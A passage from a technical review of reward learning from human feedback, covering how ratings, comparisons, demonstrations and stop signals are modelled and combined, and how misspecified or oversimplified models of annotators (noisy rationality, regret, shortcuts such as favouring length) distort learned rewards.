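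Under the ordered logit, the loss for a rating of 4 rises as the reward moves away from that class. It is 0.69 for a reward of 1, 1.11 for 0, 2.67 for −2 and 5.59 for −5. One probability model therefore covers both the order of the classes and the distances between them. Unlike Wu and colleagues' two losses, the ordered logit counts each rating once, and it can learn the spacing of the classes from the data.

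The formula also shows how ratings and comparisons can measure the same reward. The probability of a rating above $k$ is $\sigma(R(x) - \theta_k)$, which is the Bradley–Terry probability that the segment beats an imaginary one with a reward of $\theta_k$. Comparisons can then help place the thresholds. If two segments both usually get a 4, but 95% of people prefer one of them, the Bradley–Terry model puts their rewards 2.9 apart, so the thresholds on either side of a 4 must be far apart. Unlike fixed regression targets, the thresholds can also move to fit the rewards learned from comparisons.

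However, the ordered logit, like the Bradley–Terry model, measures distance in units of noise, so it has the same trouble with the examples of the obvious typo and the dangerous dose.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Most earlier attempts to combine feedback types used demonstrations and comparisons, one after the other. Ibarz and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate an expert at Atari games, then improved it with a reward model trained on comparisons. They estimated that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour. Comparisons also help little until the policy can reach the interesting parts of a game, because before then all the clips look much alike.

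In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration, comparisons alone led to no progress. In Q\*bert, a policy trained with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons beat one trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. But they hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played rather badly.

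In the basic version of this method, the demonstrations train the policy but not the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues also tried using them as evidence about the reward, by pairing clips from the demonstrations with clips of the policy's early play and automatically labelling the demonstration as better. These extra labels mattered most in Private Eye, where adding comparisons without them made the policy much worse than plain imitation.

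According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), Erdem Bıyık and colleagues (2022) also kept demonstrations and comparisons in separate phases. Jeon and colleagues found some support for starting with demonstrations in simulations on small grid maps. At each step, their algorithm selected whichever feedback type would rule out the most possible rewards. It did best by selecting demonstrations early and comparisons later, to settle the details. The simulated feedback contained no mistakes, so the result may not hold for a clumsy demonstrator.

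### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz and colleagues tested a wider range of feedback in ten simulated tasks. In six, a policy controlled a body such as a cheetah or a humanoid, one involved a robot arm, and three involved driving. A program produced six feedback types:

- ratings of segments from 1 to 10
- comparisons between segments
- demonstrations by previously trained expert policies
- corrections, which replaced a segment with a better one by an expert policy
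- descriptions, which gave the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions
- descriptive preferences, which said which of two such groups was better.

Each feedback type had its own reward model, trained on 10,000 segments or groups. The models for ratings and descriptions used a regression loss, and the others used the Bradley–Terry loss. Each demonstration was treated as preferred to random behaviour so that it could be used in the Bradley–Terry loss.

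Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best policies, although demonstrations did better in Swimmer. Comparisons, the standard choice in RLHF, had no general advantage. But descriptions had a built-in advantage, because each one gave the reward model the reward for a single step, whereas a rating covers up to 50 steps and the model has to infer which of them account for it. A person would also be unlikely to describe 10,000 groups of joint angles and motor commands.

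The researchers then added noise to the feedback. Reward models trained on descriptions were affected least, while those trained on ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward. The policies often still did surprisingly well, and moderate noise sometimes improved them, especially with corrections. This ranking depends on how noise in one type of feedback, such as ratings, is matched to noise in another, such as demonstrations, and the researchers acknowledge that their choices were simple. The order could change if the noise were based on measurements of people's actual errors.

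A reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well the policies trained on it performed. In Humanoid, policies came close to the experts' level with reward models that correlated only weakly with the true reward. In Ant, the correlation was high, but the policies fell well short of the experts.

Metz and colleagues combined the feedback types by averaging the six reward models' outputs, both with and without giving more weight to models with more certain predictions. In HalfCheetah, the average did as well as the best single feedback type. In Walker2d, it did no better than a typical single type, and sometimes worse. In an earlier HalfCheetah experiment with five feedback types, every pair without corrections did better than either type alone, while combinations that included corrections did worse. Leaving out the weakest feedback type therefore helped, but the researchers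 could identify it only because they knew the true reward.

These results don't show what happens when one reward has to explain all the feedback, because each of the six models learned its own reward, on its own scale, before the averaging.

### One reward with four probability models

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) trained a single reward model on comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. Three of them had also worked on the study of six feedback types.

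One network, the reward encoder, takes a situation and an action and outputs a normal distribution over the reward, whose spread represents how uncertain the reward is. Another network estimates each action's value, the total reward that can follow it. Each feedback type has its own probability model. Comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, and ratings use the ordered logit. Demonstrations use the choice formula at every step, with each action's value in place of its reward.

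The model for stops uses the moment at which the person intervenes. Let $\Delta_t$ be the amount by which the action at step $t$ falls short of the best one available. The chance of a stop at step $\tau$, if none has happened yet, is

$$h_\tau = 1 - \exp\Big(-\kappa \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\,\tau - t}\, \Delta_t\Big).$$

A larger $\kappa$ means the person is less patient, and a smaller $\rho$ means they forget old mistakes sooner. Suppose $\kappa$ is 1, $\rho$ is 0.5, and the first three actions fall short by 0, 1 and 2. The chances of a stop at those steps are then 0%, 63% and 92%. If the person waits until the third step to stop, then under the model the second action was probably not so bad.

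Baur and colleagues tested the method on three small grid maps and three standard control tasks, using only synthetic feedback. A score of 0 means the policy was no better than random, and 100 means it matched a policy trained on the true reward. Each score is an average of ten runs.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
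| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

The combination did best on the grids, where no single feedback type did well on all three maps. In LunarLander, demonstrations alone did much better than the combination. Averaging separately trained reward models, as Metz and colleagues had done, gave 94.1 on the sparse grid but only 54.9 on the cliff, 47.3 on the trap and 59.9 in LunarLander. These results are good evidence that training one reward model on all the feedback works better than averaging separate models, at least when the simulated people behave as the probability models assume.

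### The same number of labels

On the grids, the combined model learned from 385 labels (64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration), while the model trained only on comparisons had 64. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second test that gave every model the same number of labels, 64 for most tasks and 256 for LunarLander, and used a search to choose how to divide them between feedback types.

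| Task | Best single type | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 (demonstrations and ratings) | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 (demonstrations and ratings) | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 74.5 (comparisons) | 75.5 (comparisons and ratings) | 46.3 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 (demonstrations and ratings) | 112.4 |

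Nearly every model scored close to 100 in Acrobot and CartPole. On two of the three grids, the model trained on comparisons alone now beats the one trained on all four feedback types. Many of the grid scores have standard errors of about 10 points, so the difference on the sparse grid could be due to chance, but the difference on the trap grid is too large to be. Much of the combined model's lead in the first test therefore came from having more labels.

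On the cliff, demonstrations and ratings together still did far better than either alone. Picking the best of six pairs inflates the result, but the gap between 99.1 and 61.6 is large, and the standard error for the pair was only 0.4. A demonstration shows one good route, while ratings also cover the places a good route avoids. When labels are few, two complementary types of feedback seem to be more useful than a little of every type.

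A whole demonstration and a press of the stop button each count as one label, so the equal totals don't mean equal effort. The test doesn't measure hours of work, which a developer would care about more than the number of labels.

### Has the need for balancing gone?

Baur and colleagues say that their method needs no manual balancing of feedback types. Its loss is

$$L = \sum_m L_m + a\, L_{\text{prior}} + b\, L_{\text{value}},$$

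where $L_m$ is minus the log-probability of the feedback of type $m$. None of these terms has a weight, but two penalties do. $L_{\text{prior}}$ keeps rewards close to a standard normal distribution unless the feedback gives a reason to move them. $L_{\text{value}}$ keeps the two networks consistent, so that the reward for a step matches the value before it minus the discounted value after it.

The weight $b$ affects how much demonstrations and stops count relative to comparisons and ratings. Comparisons and ratings train the reward encoder directly, whereas demonstrations and stops train the value network and reach the encoder only through $L_{\text{value}}$. If $b$ were zero, demonstrations and stops would have no effect on the reward. Baur and colleagues say that these two feedback types need a $b$ above zero, and that results are stable over a wide range of values, so a developer may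 not have to set $b$ precisely.

In the test with equal totals, they chose $a$, $b$ and other settings by trying 125 to 200 combinations for each model and keeping the one whose policies scored best on the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

Dataset size also affects the balance between feedback types. If the labels are independent, their probabilities multiply, so with 64 comparisons and one demonstration, each label counts once. The formula in *MAVRL* instead averages over the labels of each type before adding the types together, so each comparison has 1/64 of the weight of the demonstration. The search for settings included an option called importance weighting, which may correct this. Giving every feedback type the same total weight is a reasonable choice, but it doesn't follow from treating the labels as evidence.

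The noise settings also act as weights, as $\beta$ does in the choice formula. In the main tests, the simulated people had the same noise settings as the probability models, but Baur and colleagues then made the settings wrong for one feedback type at a time. When they corrupted the comparisons, ratings or stops on the grids, the combined model kept at least 90% of its score. When they corrupted the demonstrations, it kept 38% on the cliff, 50% on the sparse grid and 77% on the trap. Each grid had only one demonstration among its 385 labels, so one bad demonstration did far more damage than 64 bad comparisons. This may be partly because each feedback type had equal weight, the model assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator, and a demonstration contains many separate choices.

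These scores are rather noisy. A model trained only on corrupted comparisons, which were nearly random, still scored 46.9 on the cliff, compared with 59.2 for a model trained on good comparisons.

### When one mistake affects every label

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the labels are independent given the reward, meaning that an error in one label makes errors in the others neither more nor less likely. This assumption is doubtful when all the labels come from the same person.

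Suppose a comparison, a rating and a correction each point to the better of two segments 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three agree, they are right with a probability of

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} = 98\%.$$

Suppose three labels, each correct 80% of the time, all favour the same one of two equally likely answers. If their errors are independent, the probability that they are right is 98%. If a single misunderstanding causes all the errors, the labels always agree, and the probability stays at 80%. If half the errors come from a misunderstanding that reverses every label, and the other half are independent, it is 86%. A model that assumes independence would give 98% in all three cases.

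Some shared causes do more damage than others. Someone in a bad mood may give lower ratings and press stop sooner but still prefer the same segments, because harshness cancels out in a comparison. Using several feedback types helps here, since the comparisons can show that the person's thresholds have moved. Fatigue makes every type of label noisier, so a model with a fixed $\beta$ will give too much weight to labels from the end of a long session. But if the errors aren't biased in one direction, adding labels from other people will average them out.

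A rater's misunderstanding of the task is harder to detect. Suppose the developer wants a robot to save energy, but the rater thinks it should run as fast as possible. The rater prefers the fast clips, gives them high ratings, demonstrates a sprint and corrects the robot when it slows down. The four types of feedback are consistent with each other, and each makes the model more confident in the wrong reward.

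A developer can allow for this by adding a variable $u$ for the person's state or their understanding of the task:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \sum_u P(u) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r, u).$$

The labels now only have to be independent given both the reward and the person's state. To estimate $u$, the developer needs several people to judge the same segments, because with only one rater, the developer can't distinguish a misunderstood task from a different reward.

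Neither simulation study tested what happens when a person misunderstands the task in a way that affects all their feedback. Metz and colleagues added random noise to each label. Baur and colleagues also corrupted all four feedback types at once, which cut the combined model's score to between 43% and 56% of its normal level, but the errors in each type were separate and random.

### What people's own feedback shows

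People's errors do seem to carry over from one label to another. For example, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked irrelevant texts as less factual. The NVIDIA annotators' scores closely matched their later comparisons, which could mean that both labels measure the quality of the answers well. But the annotators may also have stuck to a first impression, or wanted to be consistent with the scores they had just given.

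Data like NVIDIA's could distinguish between these explanations, because several people judged each answer. If labels are independent given the reward, one annotator's comparison should agree with another annotator's scores as often as with their own, provided that both score equally carefully. If people's comparisons agree better with their own scores, something besides the quality of the answers affects both labels.

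Other studies with people are less suited to this test. White and colleagues had 20 participants give both ratings and comparisons, but trained a separate policy on each type of feedback. Ibarz and colleagues took demonstrations from an expert player and, in some experiments, comparisons from contractors. Shaunak Mehta and Dylan Losey combined demonstrations, corrections and preferences in work on physical interaction with robots, but according to Baur and colleagues, design choices such as how often to sample each feedback type still fixed the balance between them.

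Jeon and colleagues point out that independence also breaks when people can choose which kind of feedback to give. If someone could have corrected a robot but switched it off instead, they probably thought that no correction would be good enough. In one of their simulations, a robot has to reach a goal without crossing lava. When every available correction leads through the lava, a sensible person switches the robot off. A robot that takes this choice into account becomes more certain that lava is bad than one that considers only that it was switched off.

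Taking the choice of feedback type into account lowered the robot's losses when the simulated people chose well. When they chose at random, it led the robot to a worse reward than ignoring the choice would have. Someone who presses stop because the button is closer than the robot's arm would cause the same problem.

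## Can the model of the person contain several strategies?

None of the joint methods models a person as having several ways of judging. These methods fit a reward and a model of how the person judges to the same labels. The policy then trains on the reward, and the developer sets the model of the person aside after training. If that model is right, a habit such as favouring long answers stays out of the reward.

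### The case against noisy rationality

Most reward learning assumes that people pick the better option apart from random error. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that this is too simple and call for models that are personal, contextual and dynamic. The Boltzmann distribution is the choice formula with $\beta$, and a single fixed $\beta$ can't represent differences between people, between settings or over time. For example, a novice can't judge everything an expert can, a doctor may check an AI system's advice more carefully than someone talking to a phone assistant, and anyone's energy can fade during a long session.

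Their position paper has no experiments, so it can't show how much accuracy the simple assumption loses. They also concede the main argument for simple models, which is that such models keep learning tractable. To measure the loss in accuracy, researchers need a rival formula and data from people.

### Judging by regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, supply both. The usual formula compares the rewards that two segments collect. Theirs compares how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that anyone could still collect from situation $s$. If actions have predictable results, the regret of segment $A$ is

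$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R(A) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big], \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big).$$

Suppose a van loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps closer, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips total −2 points, so the usual formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first clip has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$, and the second has a regret of $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. The regret formula therefore gives the better clip a 98% chance.

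The usual formula has another weakness in tasks like this. If every step earned 1 point instead of losing 1, both clips would gain 4 points, so the formula would predict the same choices. But the best policy would now be to drive around forever. A constant shift like this is harmless for chatbot answers, but here it reverses the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret always determines which policies are best, while preferences based on summed reward sometimes don't.

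They tested both formulas with people who played a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. They taught players the rewards as dollar amounts, then asked them to compare clips. After removing players who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret did better than summed reward but left most of the variation unexplained.

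The difference mattered more for the policies. With about 18 to 90 preferences, reward functions learned with the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the summed-reward formula. With about 180 or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected some of the clips to help the summed-reward formula, because without them its policies drove worse than a random policy.

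The regret formula still models everyone as using one procedure. It also assumes people can recognise the best behaviour and requires an estimate of $V^*$ for every reward the learner considers. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the developer assumes summed reward. The network then learns how far each action falls short of the best one, and the developer treats that number as a reward.

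The choice between the two formulas has mattered little for chatbots so far. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) explains that most RLHF treats a whole answer as one decision, which removes most of the difference between the formulas. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the difference returns when people judge intermediate steps of reasoning, because they have to imagine where each step could lead.

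### A rationality level for each feedback type

A smaller change keeps the choice formula but lets $\beta$ vary. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fit a separate value $\beta_m$ for each feedback type $m$. They first ask people to give feedback as if they wanted some known reward $r'$, then choose the value that makes this feedback most probable:

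$$\hat\beta_m = \arg\max_{\beta} \sum_i \log P(c_i \mid r', \beta).$$

In simulations on small grid maps, overestimating $\beta$ did much more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a person slips and picks an option worth 1 point less than the other. With a $\beta$ of 1, this choice has a probability of 27% under the true reward, so the true reward remains a plausible explanation. With a $\beta$ of 5, the probability is 0.7%, so a single slip almost rules out the true reward. Underestimating $\beta$ only makes the learner slower to settle on a reward.

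Ghosal and colleagues' advice to err toward a lower $\beta$ doesn't carry over directly to ordinary reward models, because they chose among 1,000 candidate rewards on a fixed scale. A neural network trained only on comparisons can cancel a lower $\beta$ by scaling up its rewards, and the larger gaps between rewards then have a stronger effect on the policy.

In a user study, seven people gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and answered easier comparison questions. Fitting $\beta$ improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting $\beta$ helped most when the program chose which feedback to request. In the simulations, demonstrations were the most informative when people were very accurate, but comparisons were better when people made many mistakes. So the common practice of starting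 with demonstrations can be wrong when the demonstrator is clumsy.

Developers can also vary $\beta$ between people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes methods that give each annotator their own $\beta$, so that the program can select which annotator to ask.

However, a number for accuracy, such as $\beta$, can't represent a strategy. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases and found that fitting $\beta$ helped when the people were short-sighted or fixated on extreme moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. A learner given the exact bias often did far better than one with a fitted $\beta$, so describing the person correctly can help a lot.

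*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) goes further by allowing for people who make the same mistake consistently. Its model predicted people's behaviour better than the standard formula did, but the paper leaves reward learning to future work.

### Learning a person's decision rules

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to learn the rules themselves. In their model, a person first edits each feature of an option, perhaps by ignoring it or noting only whether it passes a threshold, and then combines the results. With features $a_i$ and $b_i$, the probability of choosing $A$ is

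$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \big[h_i(a_i; c_A) - h_i(b_i; c_B)\big]\Big).$$

Each function $h_i$ is an editing rule learned from the person's choices. The context $c$ contains other features of the same option, so one feature can change how the person treats another.

They derive this form from a few assumptions about choice. Swapping the order of two options shouldn't change the preference. The probability of choosing A over C should follow from the probabilities for A over B and B over C. The effects of changing two features should combine in a regular way, unless one of the features belongs to the context. They also assume, as a technical condition, that every probability between 0 and 1 occurs for some pair.

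The data came from 15 people in one study and 40 in another, who chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person. The table shows the average share of new choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Editing rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |

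For real people the gain was at most one percentage point. The model's advantage is that people can read the rules it learned. For one participant, extra years of life seemed to matter only when the patient had no dependents, and having one dependent counted about as much as having several. The model predicted 78% of this person's choices, and logistic regression predicted 76%. The rules are plausible, but the experiment did not separately record how the participant decided. Cousins and colleagues say that the interpretability of their models still needs testing with users.

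The model also has less room for several strategies than its description suggests. The paper says that its transitivity assumption doesn't presuppose a single hidden utility. But its theorem shows that this assumption, together with the order rule and the technical condition, gives every option a single score and makes choices depend on the difference between the options' scores.

The learned model gives each patient a single score, so it can only approximate some simple rules, including one that the researchers used to simulate a person. The rule gives one point to whichever patient in a pair would gain more years of life. Suppose three patients would gain 5, 10 and 15 years. Under the rule, the patient who would gain more leads by one point in every pair. But if single scores put the 15-year patient one point above the 10-year patient, and the 10-year patient one point above the 5-year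 patient, the 15-year patient must lead the 5-year patient by two points.

Because the context contains only features of the patient, the model also can't represent someone who weighs every cue in the morning but follows only one when tired. To apply the method to chatbot answers, a developer would first have to decide which features of those answers people notice.

### Models that switch

Models in which a person changes strategy do exist in the analysis of behavioural experiments. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) combines choices with response times and assumes a hidden strategy $s_t$ on each trial. In general form, the probability of a series of choices $y_t$ and response times $\tau_t$ is

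$$P(y_{1:T}, \tau_{1:T}) = \sum_{s_{1:T}} \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\, P(y_t, \tau_t \mid s_t),$$

with $P(s_1 \mid s_0)$ standing for the chance of each starting strategy. The sum covers every possible sequence of strategies. One strategy might be "engaged", with choices that depend on learned rewards, and another "lapsed", with choices close to guesses. Because today's strategy depends on the last one, lapses can come in runs, as they would in a tired person.

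According to the paper, response times are worth adding because choices alone often don't contain enough information to estimate such mixtures reliably. But the paper covers people learning from their own rewards, not annotators judging an AI system. Nobody seems to have trained a chatbot's reward model this way.

### The same choices, different rewards

Sometimes annotators' choices give no information about which strategy produced them. Suppose annotators compare pairs of answers that differ only in length, and choose the longer one 70% of the time. They might value length, in which case the Bradley–Terry model scores the longer answer $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ higher. Or they might not value length at all, but use it as a shortcut in 40% of cases and guess in the rest, in which case they would also choose the longer answer $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 70\%$ of the time.

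Many combinations fit equally well. If annotators use the shortcut with probability $w$ and otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap $g$,

$$P(\text{longer}) = w + (1 - w)\,\sigma(g).$$

Each row of the table gives exactly 70%. The last column shows the factor by which policy training would multiply the odds of the longer answer, using the earlier penalty weight of 0.5.

| Shortcut used | Longer answer chosen otherwise | Reward gap | Effect on odds |
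|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | × 5.4 |
| 25% | 60% | 0.41 | × 2.3 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | × 1 |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 | × 0.4 |

In the last row, annotators prefer the shorter answer whenever they stop to think. A million more comparisons of the same kind would not help the developer tell which row is true.

Pairs that also differ in other ways can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the shorter answer is also more accurate, and accuracy adds 4 points to its reward. If annotators value length, they should choose the longer answer only 4% of the time. If they use the shortcut in 40% of cases, they should choose it 41% of the time. A mixture model could detect this difference, but only if annotators use the shortcut equally often on every pair. If they may use it more on some pairs than on others, the developer can again fit almost any result with either explanation.

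Even a clear 41% would not show whether annotators follow length by mistake or sometimes care about length more than anything else. Both explanations predict the same choices, but only the first justifies leaving length out of the reward.

### Why simplicity doesn't decide it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. They divide a person into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour $\pi$:

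$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Someone who observes only $\pi$ can pick any reward at all and find a planner to match, such as one that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. For annotators, three extreme explanations always fit:

- They value nothing and follow fixed habits that happen to produce these choices.
- They value making exactly these choices and carry out their wishes perfectly.
- They value the opposite and always do what they want least.

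More observation can't rule these out, because the argument already assumes complete knowledge of how the person behaves in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not single out a sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The extreme explanations need hardly anything more, whereas a realistic account of someone's values and biases needs extra detail. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also adds very little to the program, so a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. The argument depends on the choice of programming language, and they call some of their results semi-formal.

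They conclude that reward learning needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which can't be learned from observation alone. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else has acted irrationally. For annotators, one suitable assumption would be that choices made after careful reading reflect a person's values better than hurried ones.

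### When a wrong model ruins the reward

Every model of an annotator is somewhat wrong, so it matters how much harm a small error does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result, both for learning from demonstrations.

A model can be almost exactly right about a person in every situation and still lead to a very wrong reward. The proof of this constructs a person who differs from the model only at the actions in the dataset. When actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, the ones in the dataset can be a tiny part of the person's behaviour even though they are all of the evidence. Real people are unlikely to be biased in this way.

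The encouraging result limits the error under a condition. If $\theta^*$ is the true reward, written as a list of numbers, and $\tilde\theta$ is the learned one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D.$$

$D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the person's. The condition is strong log-concavity, which means that as the assumed reward changes, the log-probability of each action must curve downwards by at least some amount $c$, without flat stretches or second peaks. Under this condition, a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the reward.

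With a $D$ of 0.05, the squared error is at most 0.1 if $c$ is 1, but at most 10 if $c$ is 0.01. Strategies can break the condition. Someone who judges by length 40% of the time will choose the longer answer at least that often, however bad it is. This creates a flat stretch where their choices hardly change as the answer gets worse.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a pad. They collected flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these flights and tried to infer the position of the pad. They started with a model of a nearly perfect pilot and gradually mixed in the imitation policy. The inferred position became more accurate as the model became more realistic.

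This supports work on better models of people, but the experiment moved each model directly towards a known target. A developer who adds a shortcut to the model of an annotator can't be sure that the change brings it closer to how the annotator really judges. The reward in the game was also a single unknown position, which is much simpler than the quality of an answer.

Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They analyse the standard models of how behaviour depends on reward, including noisy rationality, and conclude that very mild errors in these models can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Their earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) aims to identify exactly which errors each model can tolerate. Whether annotators meet the condition that Hong and colleagues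 rely on is an empirical question.

### What could tell the accounts apart

Other evidence can separate valuing length from using it as a shortcut, if the developer accepts some assumption about what that evidence means.

Annotators could write or edit answers as well as compare them. If they choose long answers but cut them when asked to improve them, they probably place little value on length. This inference holds only if the shortcut of choosing by length affects comparisons more than editing. Developers could also pad an answer with filler and ask annotators to compare it with the original. The developer decides in advance that filler is worthless, much as Ghosal and colleagues give people a known reward. If annotators choose the padded version 70% of the time, they are using length as a shortcut in about 40% of these comparisons, assuming they otherwise choose at random. They may use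 it less when the answers also differ in content.

**Response times.** If the shortcut is quick, fast choices should nearly always favour the longer answer, while slow ones should split evenly. But people also choose quickly when their preference is strong. Cousins and colleagues included a model that uses response times, and it predicted 89% and 88% of choices in the two kidney studies, no better than logistic regression. Response times also did not help the reward models in *ResponseRank*, but neither experiment was designed to detect shortcuts.

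Varying the time limit looks more promising because the two accounts predict opposite effects. Suppose extra time reduces use of the shortcut from 40% to 10%. Annotators who don't value length would then choose the longer answer 55% of the time instead of 70%. If they do value length, extra time should make them more accurate, and doubling $\beta$ would raise the figure from 70% to 84%. No published study seems to have used this method to train a reward model. Interpreting the result still requires assuming that people express their values better when they have time.

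Annotators could explain their choices. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a loss based on people's reasons to the usual comparison loss. Three annotators then judged the resulting policies without knowing which was which. At one setting, they preferred the policy 33% of the time when it was trained without reasons and 65% of the time when it was trained with them. At another, the figures were 23% and 67%. But comparisons with a regularisation term, which restrains the reward model in a general way, reached 68% and 82% at the two settings without any reasons, and adding reasons to the regularisation gave 67% and 80%. The reasons may therefore have helped mainly by preventing overfitting. People can also give reasons that had no part in their decision.

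### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues change how people judge, rather than the model, so that a simple formula becomes correct. They tried three methods on tasks with several steps. The first showed people the summed reward or the regret of each segment, and their choices closely followed whichever formula the researchers wanted. This isn't practical, because it requires knowing the reward in advance, but it shows how closely choices can be made to match a formula. The second taught people to apply one of the formulas, and it also worked well. The third changed only the wording of the question, and it had significant effects for some formulas and settings, but not for all.

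In a follow-up experiment, people learned a formula and then had to apply it to a new task. For one of the formulas, their choices in the new task showed no sign of the training, perhaps because the formula was too tiring to apply. Annotators who move between medicine, poetry and programming would face this difficulty all the time.

In the length example, a developer could tell annotators to ignore length or to list factual errors before choosing. These instructions wouldn't reveal whether the annotators valued length to begin with. The developer has made the normative assumption that length shouldn't count, but annotators can read and dispute it.

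### Which mistake costs more?

Suppose a developer can't tell the accounts apart and has to pick one. If the developer assumes no shortcut but annotators use it 40% of the time, the longer answer gets 0.85 points too many. If the developer assumes the shortcut but annotators do value length, the longer answer gets 0.85 points too few. The first error has the larger effect, because a policy rewarded for length can easily write answers much longer than any the annotators saw, while a policy with no such reward roughly keeps the length it started with. When a feature is this easy to exaggerate, removing too much of its reward seems safer than removing too little.

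Suppose annotators choose the answer with a safety warning 70% of the time. A developer using a model with several strategies could treat this as a habit and remove it from the reward. If the annotators cared about the danger, the reward would then omit something important, even though the model would fit the data just as well. A model that can explain preferences away as habits therefore needs stronger evidence than one that takes them at face value.

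The failures of simple models are easier to recognise. A policy whose answers keep getting longer is a familiar warning sign, but when a richer model wrongly treats a value as a habit, the only sign in the policy's behaviour is that the value is missing. Richer models also have more to estimate. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier researchers who tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations found it difficult without some prior knowledge of those biases.

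Fitting $\beta$ to each feedback type is a modest first step where calibration is possible. Adding strategies makes sense when the developer has separate evidence for them and can test the resulting model under new conditions. For example, the developer could fit both accounts of length to ordinary comparisons, then use each to predict what annotators will choose when they get twice as long to read. If the mixture predicts those choices no better than the Bradley–Terry model, the developer has no good reason to use it to choose which preferences to discard.
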